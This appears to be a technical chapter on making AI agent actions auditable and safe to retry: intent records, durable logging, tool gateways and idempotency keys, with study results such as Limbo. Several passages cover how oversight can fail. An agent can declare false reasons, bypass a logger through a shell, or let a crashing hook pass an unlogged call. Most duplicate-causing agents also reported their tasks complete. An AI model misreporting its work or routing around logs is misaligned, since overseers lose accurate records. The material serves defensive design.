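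Under the proposal, an agent attaches a declaration to every request to act. The standard form includes the agent's goal, its reason, the kind of reason (such as a rule, an instruction or its own inference), its confidence from 0 to 1, and whether it thinks a person should decide. A separate enforcement component signs and stores the declaration before checking whether policy permits the action. Afterwards, it compares the declared action with the action that took place.

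That comparison covers only the name of the action. If the agent declares "delete volume" and the component deletes the volume, the two match even if the agent's stated reason was false. Sato claims in the draft's problem statement that intent reconstructed after the event can be rebutted but committed intent can't. That is hard to reconcile with the security section, where Sato concedes that a compromised agent may declare something other than its actual reasoning. The concession is right, because a signature can show what the agent declared and when, but not whether the declaration was true.

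The weakness matters more when declarations affect what an agent is permitted to do. In the May version of the draft, Sato gives a sample rule that permits a payment if the agent declares it is acting on an instruction. The agent must name the source of the instruction, but the draft's listed checks don't include looking that instruction up. An agent that mistook a line in a customer's email for an order from its employer could satisfy the rule.

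The June version does more about exaggerated confidence. It forbids granting extra privileges based on declared confidence alone. It also calls for a warning if, over at least ten declarations, more than 40% of the high-confidence ones were refused or referred to a person. This rate measures how well the agent predicts the policy, not how often it is right. If an agent confidently deletes the wrong volume with permission, the mistake doesn't count toward the warning.

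A lighter design works without a new protocol. The harness adds two mandatory arguments to its shell tool, a type and a reason, and rejects any command that lacks them. The type comes from a short list: gathering information, changing state, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work, setting up, reverting a change, or cleaning up the agent's own temporary files. The type depends on the command's purpose, so deleting vol-17 is a change of state because it is part of the job, while deleting the agent's own scratch file is cleaning up.

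If the model has to choose its purpose from a fixed list, the harness can catch some contradictions without understanding the task. For example, if the model declares that it is gathering information and the command contains `rm`, which deletes files, the harness can refuse the call. The harness can't recognise every command that changes something, so the check will miss some false declarations. It also can't catch a bad command that comes with a plausible reason.

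Neither design establishes that the stated reason led the model to act. Li's results are also a reason for caution about agents' accounts of their own work. In 90% of the episodes in which an agent had duplicated an effect, it reported the task as completed, although its final report had a place for listing uncertain operations. An agent may have had no sign that a delayed request had gone through, so this isn't evidence of dishonesty. Li could check these reports of what happened against a ledger of every effect, but no such ledger exists for a model's reasons for acting.

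The closest substitute is to change the circumstance cited in the reason and see whether the model's choice changes. If the harness saved the conversation, an investigator can remove the message reporting a successful export and ask the same model for its next step several times, because its answers vary. If the model proposes the deletion just as often without that message, it probably didn't choose deletion because the archive existed. This test shows how the model tends to behave, but it can't prove what caused the call on Friday night.

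The stated reason is still worth storing, mainly because it contains claims that people can check. If the model wrote "all their data is in the archive" but the export missed a folder, an investigator who reads that claim knows to check the export. The harness can also use the field to stop a call, for example when the model states that a person should decide or declares a type that contradicts the command. But a good reason should never be enough to allow a call that policy would otherwise block, because a model can write the same confident sentence whether or not it is right about the archive.

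## When the record is written, and what a crash leaves behind

The record for vol-17 helps the engineer only if it reached storage before the deletion request left the harness. The harness therefore has to follow a fixed order for every call that needs a record.

### The write protocol

1. Fix the arguments. The harness turns the model's proposal into the exact request it will send. Here it replaces the name vol-17 with the permanent ID, fills in default values and computes the hash.
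2. Check authority. It confirms that policy allows the call and that any approval covers these exact arguments. If not, it logs the refusal and stops.
3. Capture prior state. It reads the facts that make the action acceptable, such as whether the volume is detached, and saves a before-image if recovery might need one. The before-image has to be in durable storage before the harness writes a record that points to it.
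4. Append the intent record to the log.
5. Wait until the record is durable.
6. Send the call, using the arguments in the record.
7. Receive the reply. A success or a definite rejection is a known result. A timeout isn't, so the harness can note it in the log but must leave the intent open.
8. Append the completion record.

Joshi adds that the harness should store each result before showing it to anyone. Otherwise a person might act on a result that a crash then erases from the log.

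Step 1 can fail without anyone noticing. Some harnesses type commands into an interactive shell, which may rewrite them, for example by replacing an exclamation mark with text from an earlier command. The machine then runs a different command from the one in the log. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tests a repair tool, Intact, that switches off this rewriting before it types. With Intact, none of the calls in the 30 typed test cases changed. The researchers also replayed recorded actions from 173 failed cases in which the call had changed before execution, and 137 of them succeeded with Intact. The model's choices were the same in both runs, so the fault lay in the harness.

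### What "durable" requires

When a program writes to a file, the operating system normally keeps the data in memory and copies it to disk later. A record still in memory survives a crash of the harness, because the operating system is still running, but a power failure erases it. To protect the record from a power failure, the harness has to make the operating system write it to disk immediately, usually by calling `fsync`, and wait for that call to finish.

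Joshi's own harness uses only the weaker option, handing each record to the operating system and continuing. The tests behind Joshi's rule only kill the harness process, so they provide no evidence about power failures.

The forced write is worthwhile for an irreversible action because the delay it adds is small compared with the seconds a model usually takes to choose the action. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured a median of about 2 milliseconds for a small change to a local PostgreSQL database, including the wait for a durable commit.

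The completion record doesn't need a forced write of its own. If a power failure erases it, the closed intent looks open again, and someone makes an unnecessary check. When the harness forces the next intent record to disk, all earlier records in the same file are forced to disk too. The four steps for account 4417 therefore need five forced writes instead of eight, one for each intent and one at the end.

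A crash can also cut a record off partway through a line. Joshi's harness ends the broken line and skips it when reading the log. If the broken line was an intent record, the harness had not finished step 5, so it had not sent the call.

A single disk can fail permanently or be lost when a rented cloud machine is shut down. A replicated log keeps copies on several machines and confirms a record only after enough of them have stored it. With three copies, a system usually waits for two, so at least one copy remains if any one machine is lost. *LogAct* describes versions of its log with three levels of protection. One keeps entries in memory and loses them in any crash. Another uses SQLite, a small database on the same machine, and survives a restart but not the loss of the machine. The most protected version stores entries in a remote database.

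With a remote log, the confirmation can also be lost, and the harness then can't determine whether its record exists. This is harmless as long as the harness hasn't sent the call, because it can append the record again with the same action identifier, and readers of the log can treat the two copies as one.

### A crash at each point

Suppose the harness follows all eight steps and crashes somewhere along the way. For the deletion of vol-17, the possible outcomes are:

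| When the harness crashes | Log after restart | State of vol-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record is written | No record | Untouched |
| After the record, before sending | Open intent | Untouched |
| After sending, before the effect | Open intent | Untouched so far, but the deletion may still happen |
| After the effect, before the completion record | Open intent | Deleted |
| After the completion record | Intent and completion record | Deleted |

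An open intent is consistent with all three middle rows, because they differ only in what happened after the harness wrote its last entry, partly on the provider's machines.

The third row is the most awkward case because the outcome can change while the engineer is checking. The provider may have queued the request, so the volume could be there when she checks and gone a minute later. An effect that occurs after the caller has stopped waiting is called a late commit. Late commits can also happen on the agent's own machine. Joshi saw some harnesses leave a command running after a crash, so a call marked as unknown in the log completed later, although in three test runs of Joshi's harness, the running command stopped when the harness did.

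The harness can narrow the ambiguity by writing a second entry just before step 6 to record that it is about to send. If an intent record has no such entry, the harness never sent the call. The second entry needs its own forced write, so it is worth adding only if something slow, such as a person's approval, comes between the intent record and the call. If the two entries are a millisecond apart, few crashes will fall between them.

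### When a missing record proves that nothing happened

In the table, the only row without a record is one in which nothing happened. A missing record rules out an action only if the agent cannot act without going through the logger.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's log lists three emails, while a mail gateway's log lists four. The agent's log would look the same whether or not the fourth email was sent, so nobody can use it to rule that email out. The gateway's log can be used to rule out emails it doesn't list, because all outgoing mail has to pass through the gateway.

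The account-closing agent would have the same problem if it also had a shell tool and could read the storage provider's password, because it could then delete vol-17 with `curl`, a program for sending web requests. At best, the log would contain a shell command that nobody had classed as a deletion. How much we can conclude from a missing record therefore depends largely on where the logger runs.

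### Hooks in the harness

The easiest place to add a logger is a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before each tool call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers such a hook. *LogAct* uses it to connect Claude Code to its log without access to Claude Code's source code, and calls the result a bare minimum integration.

A hook that crashes can let a call through unlogged. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that exits with code 2 blocks the tool call, but after any other error code the call goes ahead. A Python script that crashes because the disk is full normally exits with code 1, so the harness would delete the volume with no record of it. To prevent this, the developer has to catch every error in the script and exit with code 2. A newer setting, described in an unofficial guide at claude.nagdy.me, makes Claude Code block the action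 whenever the hook fails, but the default is still to continue.

The order of events can also differ from the protocol, because an intent can be logged before the call is approved. Anthropic explains that a hook that ends normally and prints nothing has not approved the call, which then goes through the usual permission checks. If a person refuses it then, the log already has an intent record for a call that was never sent. The harness needs to close such records with a "not sent" entry, or the log will fill with meaningless open intents.

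A hook also covers only the calls its own harness makes. A second agent on the same machine, or a script the first agent left running, doesn't trigger it.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate server that receives tool calls and forwards them to the target services. If only the gateway holds the storage provider's password, the agent can't delete a volume by any other route, so a missing record is good evidence that no deletion happened.

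The gateway also helps in the Friday night crash. If the harness crashes after the gateway has forwarded the deletion, the gateway can still receive the reply and write the completion record. The engineer would then find a result in the log instead of an open intent. The gateway can crash too, but it is a simpler program than the harness and runs no commands written by a model.

However, the gateway doesn't have access to the conversation, so the harness has to pass along the approval and the model's stated reason. The gateway also can't log what happens on the agent's own machine, such as deleting a local file.

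*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) proposes detailed rules for a checkpoint of this kind. Like Sato's proposal for declared intentions, it is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF and has no official standing. It dates from August 2026 and expires on 28 February 2027.

Under the draft, a tool call from the model has no effect at first. A protected component checks the agent, the tool, the destination, and whether the instruction came from a user or from text the agent retrieved. It stores evidence of its decision and only then issues a permission for that one call. The component that runs the tool, which Das calls the finality sink, hashes the arguments it is about to use and compares them with those the permission covers. If everything matches, it uses up the permission and runs the tool. So nobody can use a permission for a $12 refund to pay out $1,200, or use it twice.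 In Das's sample data, a permission lasts nine seconds.

The stored evidence takes the place of an intent record because it must exist before the permission can be used. Das doesn't count a component as a sink if the agent can skip it. If the agent could get the same effect through a shell or a browser, that route must apply the same checks or be made unable to produce the effect.

The draft is weaker on crashes. Its pseudocode uses up the permission and runs the tool as one all-or-nothing operation, which isn't possible when the tool acts on another company's servers. If the sink records that the permission is used and then crashes, the log contains a spent permission without a result. This is equivalent to an open intent, and Das gives no procedure for recovering from it. The draft also reports no implementation or measurements, and Das notes that pending patent applications cover some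 of its concepts, which may deter people from building it.

### LogAct's shared log

*LogAct* goes further than a hook or a gateway and builds the whole agent around the log. The agent consists of separate components that communicate by adding entries to the log and reading each other's. The Driver calls the model, Voters check each proposed action, the Decider counts the votes, and the Executor carries out the action. For the deletion of vol-17, the log would contain these entries in order:

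| Entry type | Added by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | A person or another agent | The request to close account 4417 |
| Inference output | Driver | The model's reply, which proposes the deletion |
| Intention | Driver | The deletion, ready to run |
| Vote | Voter | The result of a safety check |
| Commit or abort | Decider | The decision to run the deletion or drop it |
| Result | Executor | The storage provider's reply |

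The log also holds the input for each model call, and policy entries, with which an administrator changes the rules for voting.

The Executor carries out an intention only after a commit, so this second entry helps show what happened before a crash. An intention with no commit did not run, but if there is a commit and no result, the outcome is unknown.

Each entry type has its own access rights. The Executor can't add votes or commits because it runs code that the model wrote. This prevents an agent that misbehaves there from approving its own actions. The agent could still write a false result, or act on the environment without logging an intention. *LogAct* acknowledges that a corrupted Executor can cause the log to no longer match the environment.

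In normal operation, the log has at most one open intention at a time. The Driver waits for a result or an abort before it asks the model for the next action, so recovery has at most one unknown outcome to resolve. This makes the agent slower, because it can't run independent actions in parallel. *L3M* instead lets several tools run at once, each with its own identifier. A crash can then leave several intentions open, and the log doesn't show which effect happened first.

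The limit of one also depends on having a single Driver. If a standby machine takes over because the first one seems dead, both may be writing. In *LogAct*, the new Driver first adds an entry to declare that it is in charge. Suppose this entry lands at position 9 and the old Driver's next intention lands at position 10. Every component must then ignore the intention at 10, even if the old Driver wrote it before detecting the takeover.

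All this logging takes little storage or time. In one test, an agent wrote, compiled and ran a small C program, producing about 80 KB of log in 30 seconds. The system prompt, the fixed instructions that the model gets at the start, made up 70 KB of that and was logged only once by the harness. The remaining 10 KB comes to about a third of a kilobyte per second. Most of the time went on calls to the model, even when the log was in a database spread over several regions. This was one short task with small outputs, so an agent that reads large files would log much more. Voting can be slower than logging. In a separate security test, rule-based checks raised the average time per task from 6.7 to 10.6 seconds.

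### The transactional outbox

Sometimes one step has to both change the company's own database and send something outside the company. Suppose the last step for account 4417 marks the account as closed and emails the customer. If the harness updates the database and crashes before sending the email, the customer gets no email. If it sends the email first and crashes before the update, the customer is told the account is closed while it is still open.

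Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* describes the standard solution to this problem, which predates agents. Two-phase commit would keep the database and the messaging system consistent, but one of them may not support it. Instead, the program writes the message to a table in its own database, called the outbox, in the same transaction that changes the account. A separate process called a relay then sends the message and tries again if sending fails (morling.dev, *revisiting the outbox pattern*). In arc42's *transactional outbox* example, a service crashes right after the transaction commits, and the message stays in the table until the service restarts.

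An outbox row is an intent record that can't exist without the database change it belongs to. The email may still be sent twice, because a relay that crashes after sending it but before marking the row as sent will send it again. *Pattern: Transaction log tailing* (Richardson, 2026) lists duplicates as a known difficulty even for a relay that reads new messages directly from the database's log. The outbox moves the gap from the agent to the relay, whose developer has to deal with it.

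*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the outbox to agents. Its runtime puts every outside action into an outbox with its destination, content and release status. Pending and cancelled actions keep their status after a crash. If the runtime had already sent an action, it resends it only with evidence that the earlier attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it marks the action for audit or compensation. This is safer than a relay that always retries, though it can leave an email unsent until somebody looks into it.

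### One record for a thousand deletions

The record of a shell command doesn't show how far the command got, which matters most when one command has many effects. Suppose the model writes a script that deletes a thousand old files, and the harness crashes two seconds after starting it. None, some, or all of the files may be gone, and if the script used a pattern such as `*.tmp`, the record doesn't contain their names.

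LogAct's limit of one intention in flight doesn't help here, because an intention can have any number of effects. In the paper's recovery experiment, a single intention covered a loop over 816 folders. Das treats an argument that is itself a program as a failure of the scheme. That is fair, but it doesn't help a coding agent whose main tool is a shell.

For files, the simplest remedy is to separate choosing from deleting. The harness first works out which files the pattern matches, stores that list in the intent record, and then deletes only the files on the list. After a crash, it can check which files on the list still exist. This works because a file's absence is easy to observe. If the script sent a thousand emails, a list of recipients would show who was due a message but not who had received one.

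Smaller batches limit the damage in that case. With one record per 100 emails, a crash leaves at most 100 in doubt, and the harness makes about ten forced writes for the thousand emails. With one record per email, only one is in doubt, and the thousand writes take about two seconds at roughly 2 milliseconds each, which is an acceptable delay for emails to customers. The harness can write records between sends only if it controls the loop, so it needs an email tool that the model calls with a list, instead of a script that the model writes.

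Chen and colleagues have a more general method for local files. Their runtime runs the command on a copy of the working folder, compares the copy before and after, and turns the differences into a list of pending changes. In one test, a routine cleanup command deleted more files in the copy than policy allowed, and the runtime discarded the deletions before any real file was lost. Copying takes longer as the folder grows, and the method can't copy another company's service. If a crash interrupts a command, the runtime flags the command for manual review because it can't prove how far it got.

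### If the log cannot be written

A full disk or a broken network connection can make step 4 or 5 fail. The harness must then either stop or continue without a record.

If the harness can't write the intent record for an irreversible action, it should stop. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker that controls what coding agents may do and blocks any operation it can't record first. If the broker can't write the final record after an operation, it can only report the problem, because the effect has already happened. The intent stays open, and the harness shouldn't start another change until the log works again.

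The objection is that a logging fault now stops useful work. If fifty agents share one log, its failure halts all fifty, some of which may be doing urgent work. Das mentions security agents that cut a hacked computer off from the network, where a delay could do more harm than a missing record. A company can allow for this without giving up the rule. Harmless reads can continue, since they need no record. When the shared log is down, agents can write to a spare log on a local disk and copy the entries across later. The company can also list exceptions in advance for urgent, reversible actions such as disconnecting a computer. Deleting a volume can wait until logging is restored, because it is neither urgent nor reliably reversible.

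### Whether to check the precondition again

In step 3, the harness found that vol-17 was detached and tagged with account 4417. The harness may send the deletion request minutes later, after an approval or a slow write to the log, and someone could have changed the volume in the meantime. The harness can check the volume again just before sending the request, but it needs a rule for which changes should stop the call.

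Zheng and colleagues tested this with sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a stored file, on a PostgreSQL database. While an operation was pending, another program changed the data. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were irrelevant to it. The researchers compared three kinds of check, each built into the write itself:

- A global check blocks the operation if anything in the system has changed.
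- A version check blocks it if the item in question has changed at all.
- A condition check blocks it only if the facts that made the operation safe no longer hold.

All three checks stopped every unsafe write that the conditions were meant to cover. In 1,600 cases with a harmless change, the global check blocked 100% of writes, the version check blocked 80%, and the condition check blocked none. A version check would stop the deletion of vol-17, for example, because someone had corrected a spelling mistake in its description.

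The check has to be part of the write. When the harness read the facts first and then wrote without conditions, and the researchers timed the change to fall in between, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the separate check, compared with up to 66% without one. So if the storage provider accepts a condition such as "delete only if detached", the harness should send one. If it doesn't, reading the volume's state immediately before sending is still well worth doing. A condition also helps after a lost reply or a rejection, because a definite "condition not met" means the call had no effect and the harness can close the intent.

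The harness should also use the version number it read itself, never the one in the model's proposal. When the researchers used the model's number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. This part of the study tested only small models, and larger ones may copy numbers more reliably, but the harness already has the right number, so it doesn't need the model's copy.

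A condition check protects only against dangers its author thought of. The researchers added five that the conditions didn't mention, such as another job starting to use a file just before its deletion, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the item itself but missed the two recorded in other tables. The researchers prevented the deletion of a file in use by making the job and the deletion take turns through a shared lock, which requires control over both. If the company's legal department orders that account 4417's data be kept, and the order exists only in the company's own records, no condition sent to the storage provider can check for it.

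These percentages depend on the mixture of harmless and harmful changes that the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a real agent would encounter either kind. The ranking of the checks is more likely than the percentages to hold for real agents.

When a check blocks a call, the harness records that the action didn't run and then tells the model. The wording of that message strongly affects whether the model retries. In cases where no retry was safe, models retried 48.2% of the time when told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the data. Giving them the current data reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a precondition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the precondition reduced it to 1.6%. For vol-17, the harness should therefore report "not deleted: the volume is now attached to another server" and keep the check in place for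 the next attempt.

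## Retrying an interrupted action without doing it twice

When a check blocks a call, the result is known because nothing happened, but when a reply never arrives, the call may or may not have taken effect. Suppose the deletion of vol-17 went through normally on Friday night, and the harness crashed one step later, just after sending the $40 refund. The log now has an open intent for the refund. The customer may get nothing if the harness doesn't send the refund again, or $80 if it does.

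It is fairly easy to make an action happen at most once, by sending the request once, or at least once, by repeating the request until a reply arrives. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* makes this point and recommends idempotency keys, which it calls tokens, for making the action happen exactly once. A key lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request, and only the provider sees every copy that arrives.

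### The $40 refund with a key

1. The harness creates a key for this refund. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* suggests a random string long enough that two operations won't share one by accident.
2. It saves the key in the intent record, together with the exact arguments, and waits until the record is durable.
3. It sends the refund with the key attached, usually in a header of the web request.
4. The provider looks up the key and doesn't find it, so it pays the refund. It stores the key, its own reply, and enough of the arguments to compare them later.
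5. After the crash, the restarted harness finds the open intent and sends the same arguments with the same key. The provider finds the key, pays nothing and returns the stored reply. The harness writes the completion record.

Step 2 depends on the intent record because a key held only in memory is lost in the crash. The restarted harness would have to create a new one, and the provider would treat the retry as a new refund. Stripe's client libraries can create keys and retry automatically, but Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to store the key if their retries may continue after a restart.

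The record for vol-17 used a readable key built from the run and the step, which for the refund would be close-4417-a/3. This works as long as recovery copies the key from the open intent. If the restarted run is named close-4417-b and builds its own key, it sends close-4417-b/3 and the customer gets $80. A random key is also harder to guess. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) warn in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* that attackers could use guessable keys to fetch replies that a service has stored for other clients. Their text is still a draft, but an IETF working group has adopted it, so it has more backing than the individual drafts by Sato and Das.

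The repeat in step 5 can meet four situations, and the harness doesn't need to know which one it is in:

| What happened to the first request | What the repeat does |
|---|---|
| It never reached the provider | Pays the $40 |
| The provider paid, but the reply got lost | Returns the stored reply and pays nothing |
| The provider is still working on it | Returns a conflict error, so the harness waits and tries the same key again |
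| It arrives after the repeat | Pays the $40, and the provider then ignores the late request |

In the third situation, Stripe warns that a new key could start a second operation.

Services differ in how clients must send a key. Jena and colleagues report that Stripe and Adyen use a header named Idempotency-Key, PayPal uses PayPal-Request-Id, and Square expects a field in the body of the request. *Idempotency*, by the payment company Checkout.com, lists refunds among the operations that accept keys. Jena and colleagues also note that a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will act on a key at all. The harness's table of tools therefore needs to record whether each tool's service supports keys and where the key goes.

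*Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* describes clients as free to keep retrying until they get a definitive response. With version 1 of Stripe's interface, they may never get one. If the first attempt ends in a general server error (status 500), Stripe stores the error and returns it for every repeat, even though the money may have moved. The key still prevents a second refund, but somebody has to find another way to check whether the first one happened. In version 2, a repeat makes Stripe try to complete failed or half-finished work. Stripe doesn't store errors that occur before it starts the operation, such as a rate limit, so the harness can retry those with the same key.

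### Changed arguments and expired keys

Suppose the restarted harness asks the model again instead of using the saved arguments, and this time the model proposes $45. If the harness sends the new amount under the old key, Stripe returns an error. Stripe has done this since September 2015, according to its *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015). Before then, it returned an error only if the client reused the key for a different kind of operation.

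The error stops the second payment, but services don't have to return it because the draft standard makes storing a fingerprint of the arguments optional. A service that compares only the keys would return its stored reply to the $40 refund, and a harness that doesn't check the reply would record a refund of $45.

Retrying with a new key after this error is a mistake because it could pay $40 and then $45. Stripe tells developers to establish before doing this that the original operation didn't succeed and isn't still running. A harness with intent records can more simply resend the saved arguments and settle the $40 refund. If $45 was the right amount, refunding the missing $5 is a separate decision with its own record.

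Keys also expire. The billing company Chargebee recognises a repeat for 30 minutes, Checkout.com for 24 hours by default, and Lead Bank for 48 hours. Stripe recognises one for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and for 30 days in version 2. By nine on Monday morning, almost 59 hours after the crash, only Stripe's version 2 is certain to still recognise the key.

For version 1, Stripe advises against retrying after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one, and recommends looking up the refund instead. Recovery with keys should therefore run automatically within minutes of the restart. The intent record's deadline field specifies when the recovery software should stop.

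### When the model words the refund differently

A harness that hasn't saved the model's reply has to query the model again after a crash. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic varies with how the provider groups requests.

This causes trouble if the harness computes the key from the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds its key by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, the arguments and a time bucket (a fixed interval such as an hour). Suppose the refund tool has a field for a note. The model first writes "Unused subscription time" and after the crash writes "Refund for unused months". The amount and the customer are the same, but the new note changes the hash, so the refund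 goes through twice and the customer gets $80. With hourly buckets, the hash also changes if the wording is identical but the first attempt is at 22:59 and the repeat is at 23:01.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected fields only and, by default, returns the first result for any match within 24 hours. Leaving the note out of the key solves the wording problem but makes it more likely that a new refund will be mistaken for a retry. If the company owes the customer $40 for each of two months, the second refund may look like a repeat, and the customer gets only $40.

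Letting the model choose the key isn't reliable either. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) tested this in a 17-episode pilot, in which a small model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote code to continue a task after a failure. The code was supposed to make each change through a wrapper, with an identifier for the operation, but the model gave a new identifier to an operation it had already attempted. Identifiers computed from the content missed some harmful repeats and also matched repeats that the task required. In one version of the test, 503 of 823 write requests bypassed the wrapper. None of 184 did once the software rejected direct writes.

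A personal blog, tianpan.co (2026), recommends creating the key once, before the retry loop, so that every attempt uses the same key. It also suggests storing the model's reply under its own key, so that a lost connection to the model doesn't produce a second answer. For tool calls, the post proposes a key hashed from the workflow, the tool and the arguments. This is safe only while the stored reply is available, because a new reply may word the arguments differently and so change the key.

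The harness creates a key when it writes the intent record, so it doesn't have to recognise the refund by its wording. After a crash, it settles the open intent before calling the model again. The model then receives "$40 refund paid" instead of a timeout. If the model proposes another refund, the harness treats it as a new decision with its own authority check, record and key.

### Why checking first can still pay twice

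Some payment systems don't accept a key. An agent using one can check the customer's refunds and pay only if the $40 is missing. However, Li proves that no method of this kind can guarantee a single effect when an earlier request may commit late and the delay has no known limit.

The proof compares two situations. In one, the request got lost and the refund will never happen. In the other, the request is waiting in a queue and the provider will carry it out later. In both, all the harness gets is a timeout, followed by a list of refunds without the $40 one.

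Suppose a recovery method guarantees that a refund is paid within ten minutes even if the original request was lost. It must resend the refund within those ten minutes. If the original request is instead queued for an hour, the harness can't distinguish this from a lost request during the first ten minutes, so it resends the refund here too. The original then goes through an hour after the crash, and the customer receives $80 in total.

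A more capable model can't get around this, because nothing it can read shows whether the request was lost or is still in flight. Never resending avoids a double payment, but the customer gets nothing if the request was lost. A person at the payment provider who can see the queue could settle the question. A published limit on how long a request can stay in flight could also settle it. The harness would wait for that limit plus any delay before a refund appears in the list, then check the list once.

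Li also proves that reusing one key does guarantee a single effect. Every copy of the request, including the one in the queue, has the same key, so the provider executes at most one of them. The harness keeps sending the request until it gets an acknowledgement, so the provider executes at least one.

This holds whether the first request got lost, succeeded, arrived late, arrived twice or stopped partway through a batch. It assumes that the service never executes requests with the same key twice, returns the original result to repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Real services only partly meet these conditions. A service that has deleted an expired key will execute a repeated request again, and Stripe stores server errors and returns them to repeats, so the harness may never get its acknowledgement.

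### The Limbo study

Li used Limbo, the sandbox described earlier, to measure how much this matters. In 25,930 episodes, nine models from five providers carried out tasks such as billing several customers or announcing a software release. The models ran in a minimal harness, and some also ran in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. An episode counts as a duplicate even if the agent later reversed the extra effect, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice.

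In Limbo's normal setting, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accept a key. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate in that setting. It omits gpt-4.1, which completed only part of the design.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The effect happened but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The effect happened but the service returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
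| The effect happened 90 seconds after the request | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

When a reply was lost, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying, found that it had, and did not repeat it. Checking fails when the commit is late, because the model finds no effect and sends the request again before the first one commits. Double delivery produces no error, so the model has no reason to check, and only an idempotency key sent with the first attempt can prevent the duplicate.

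In late-commit episodes, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate, nearly always with a service whose listings lag. Limbo's Sent folder lags by 120 seconds, so an email that leaves 90 seconds after the request may not appear until 210 seconds after it. An agent that gets a timeout after 30 seconds and then waits the documented 120 seconds checks the folder 150 seconds after the request and finds nothing.

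Frontier models duplicated writes less often when they had no listing to check. The duplication rate was 13% with no listing, 28% with an up-to-date listing and 31% with a delayed one. Agents with a listing relied on it, while those without one usually asked the simulated human operator, who could see what had happened.

Li then changed only the services, so that every unsafe write accepted a key. The four models in this comparison attached keys in 98% of episodes without being instructed to, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% in late commits and from 74% to 7% under double delivery. Sah and colleagues found a similar change in their own benchmark, where successful recovery rose from 33% to 97% once every service recognised repeated keys.

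The duplicates that remained in Limbo came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key later. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key after a late commit caused a duplicate, while 68% of the 56 repeats that followed a first attempt without a key caused one. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. Li suggests that the harness fix one key per intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry. The existing intent record can store this key.

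The choice of harness hardly affected the duplicate rate. For one model, gpt-5.6-sol, the rate was between 35% and 37% in all four harnesses with the normal services, and 0% in all four when every write accepted a key.

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. Agents claimed completion in 90% of them, and in 80% they also listed no operation as uncertain. A company that checks only the jobs its agents flag would miss most of these duplicates, but a log of open intents at least lists every call that timed out.

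The percentages describe what happens after a fault, so they don't show how often a working agent duplicates anything. They are also probably too low for ordinary instructions, because every task in the main experiment ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the late-commit rate for six models rose from 58% to 71%. The services are simulations. Li registered the original plan before adding the comparison with keys on every write.

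### How long is long enough to wait?

Waiting works well if the delay is short and the harness knows the limit. With Limbo's fixed 90-second delay, a harness that waited 120 seconds plus any listing delay before checking got exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. Keys reached at most 93% in the same test because they were sometimes omitted or changed. With the wait, the average episode took 3.8 simulated minutes, up from 2.9 without it.

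Li also tested delays between 40 seconds and 2 hours, drawn from a log-uniform distribution. This means that the logarithm of the delay is evenly spread, so a delay is as likely to fall between one and two minutes as between 30 minutes and an hour. The share of delayed requests still in flight after *t* seconds is

ln(7200 / *t*) ÷ ln(7200 / 40)

where 7,200 seconds is two hours. After one hour, *t* is 3,600. The top is then ln 2, or 0.693, and the bottom is ln 180, or 5.193, which gives about 13%. Half of the requests are still in flight after nine minutes.

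Li's test drew a limited number of delays from this distribution, and they came out somewhat different from the formula:

| Wait before checking | In flight, by formula | In flight, in Li's test | Exactly one effect | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 92% | 88% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| 5 minutes | 61% | 50% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| 15 minutes | 40% | 38% | 71% | 14.3 min |
| 1 hour | 13% | 18% | 84% | 49.9 min |

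Success is higher than one would expect from the in-flight columns because some agents never resent the request, and the delayed original took effect. With keys on every write, attached by software, 94% of episodes had exactly one effect, and the average episode took a minute and a half.

Suppose the $40 refund is among the delayed requests and the harness waits an hour before checking. There is about an 87% chance that the refund has gone through by then, in which case the harness finds it and stops. In the other 13% of cases, the harness finds no refund and issues another, so the customer ends up with $80. Waiting a little over two hours would remove that risk in Limbo, because Li's distribution includes no longer delays. But with a real provider, there is no known maximum delay unless the provider publishes one, and Li notes that few do. The distribution is an assumption, so the 13% illustrates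 the problem and isn't an estimate for any payment company.

The key also has to outlast these delays. Suppose the harness retries the refund at once, and the provider pays it and deletes the key 30 minutes later. If the original request arrives after that, the provider won't recognise its key and could pay the refund again. Under Li's distribution, about 27% of delayed requests would arrive this late.

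### Software that retries for the agent

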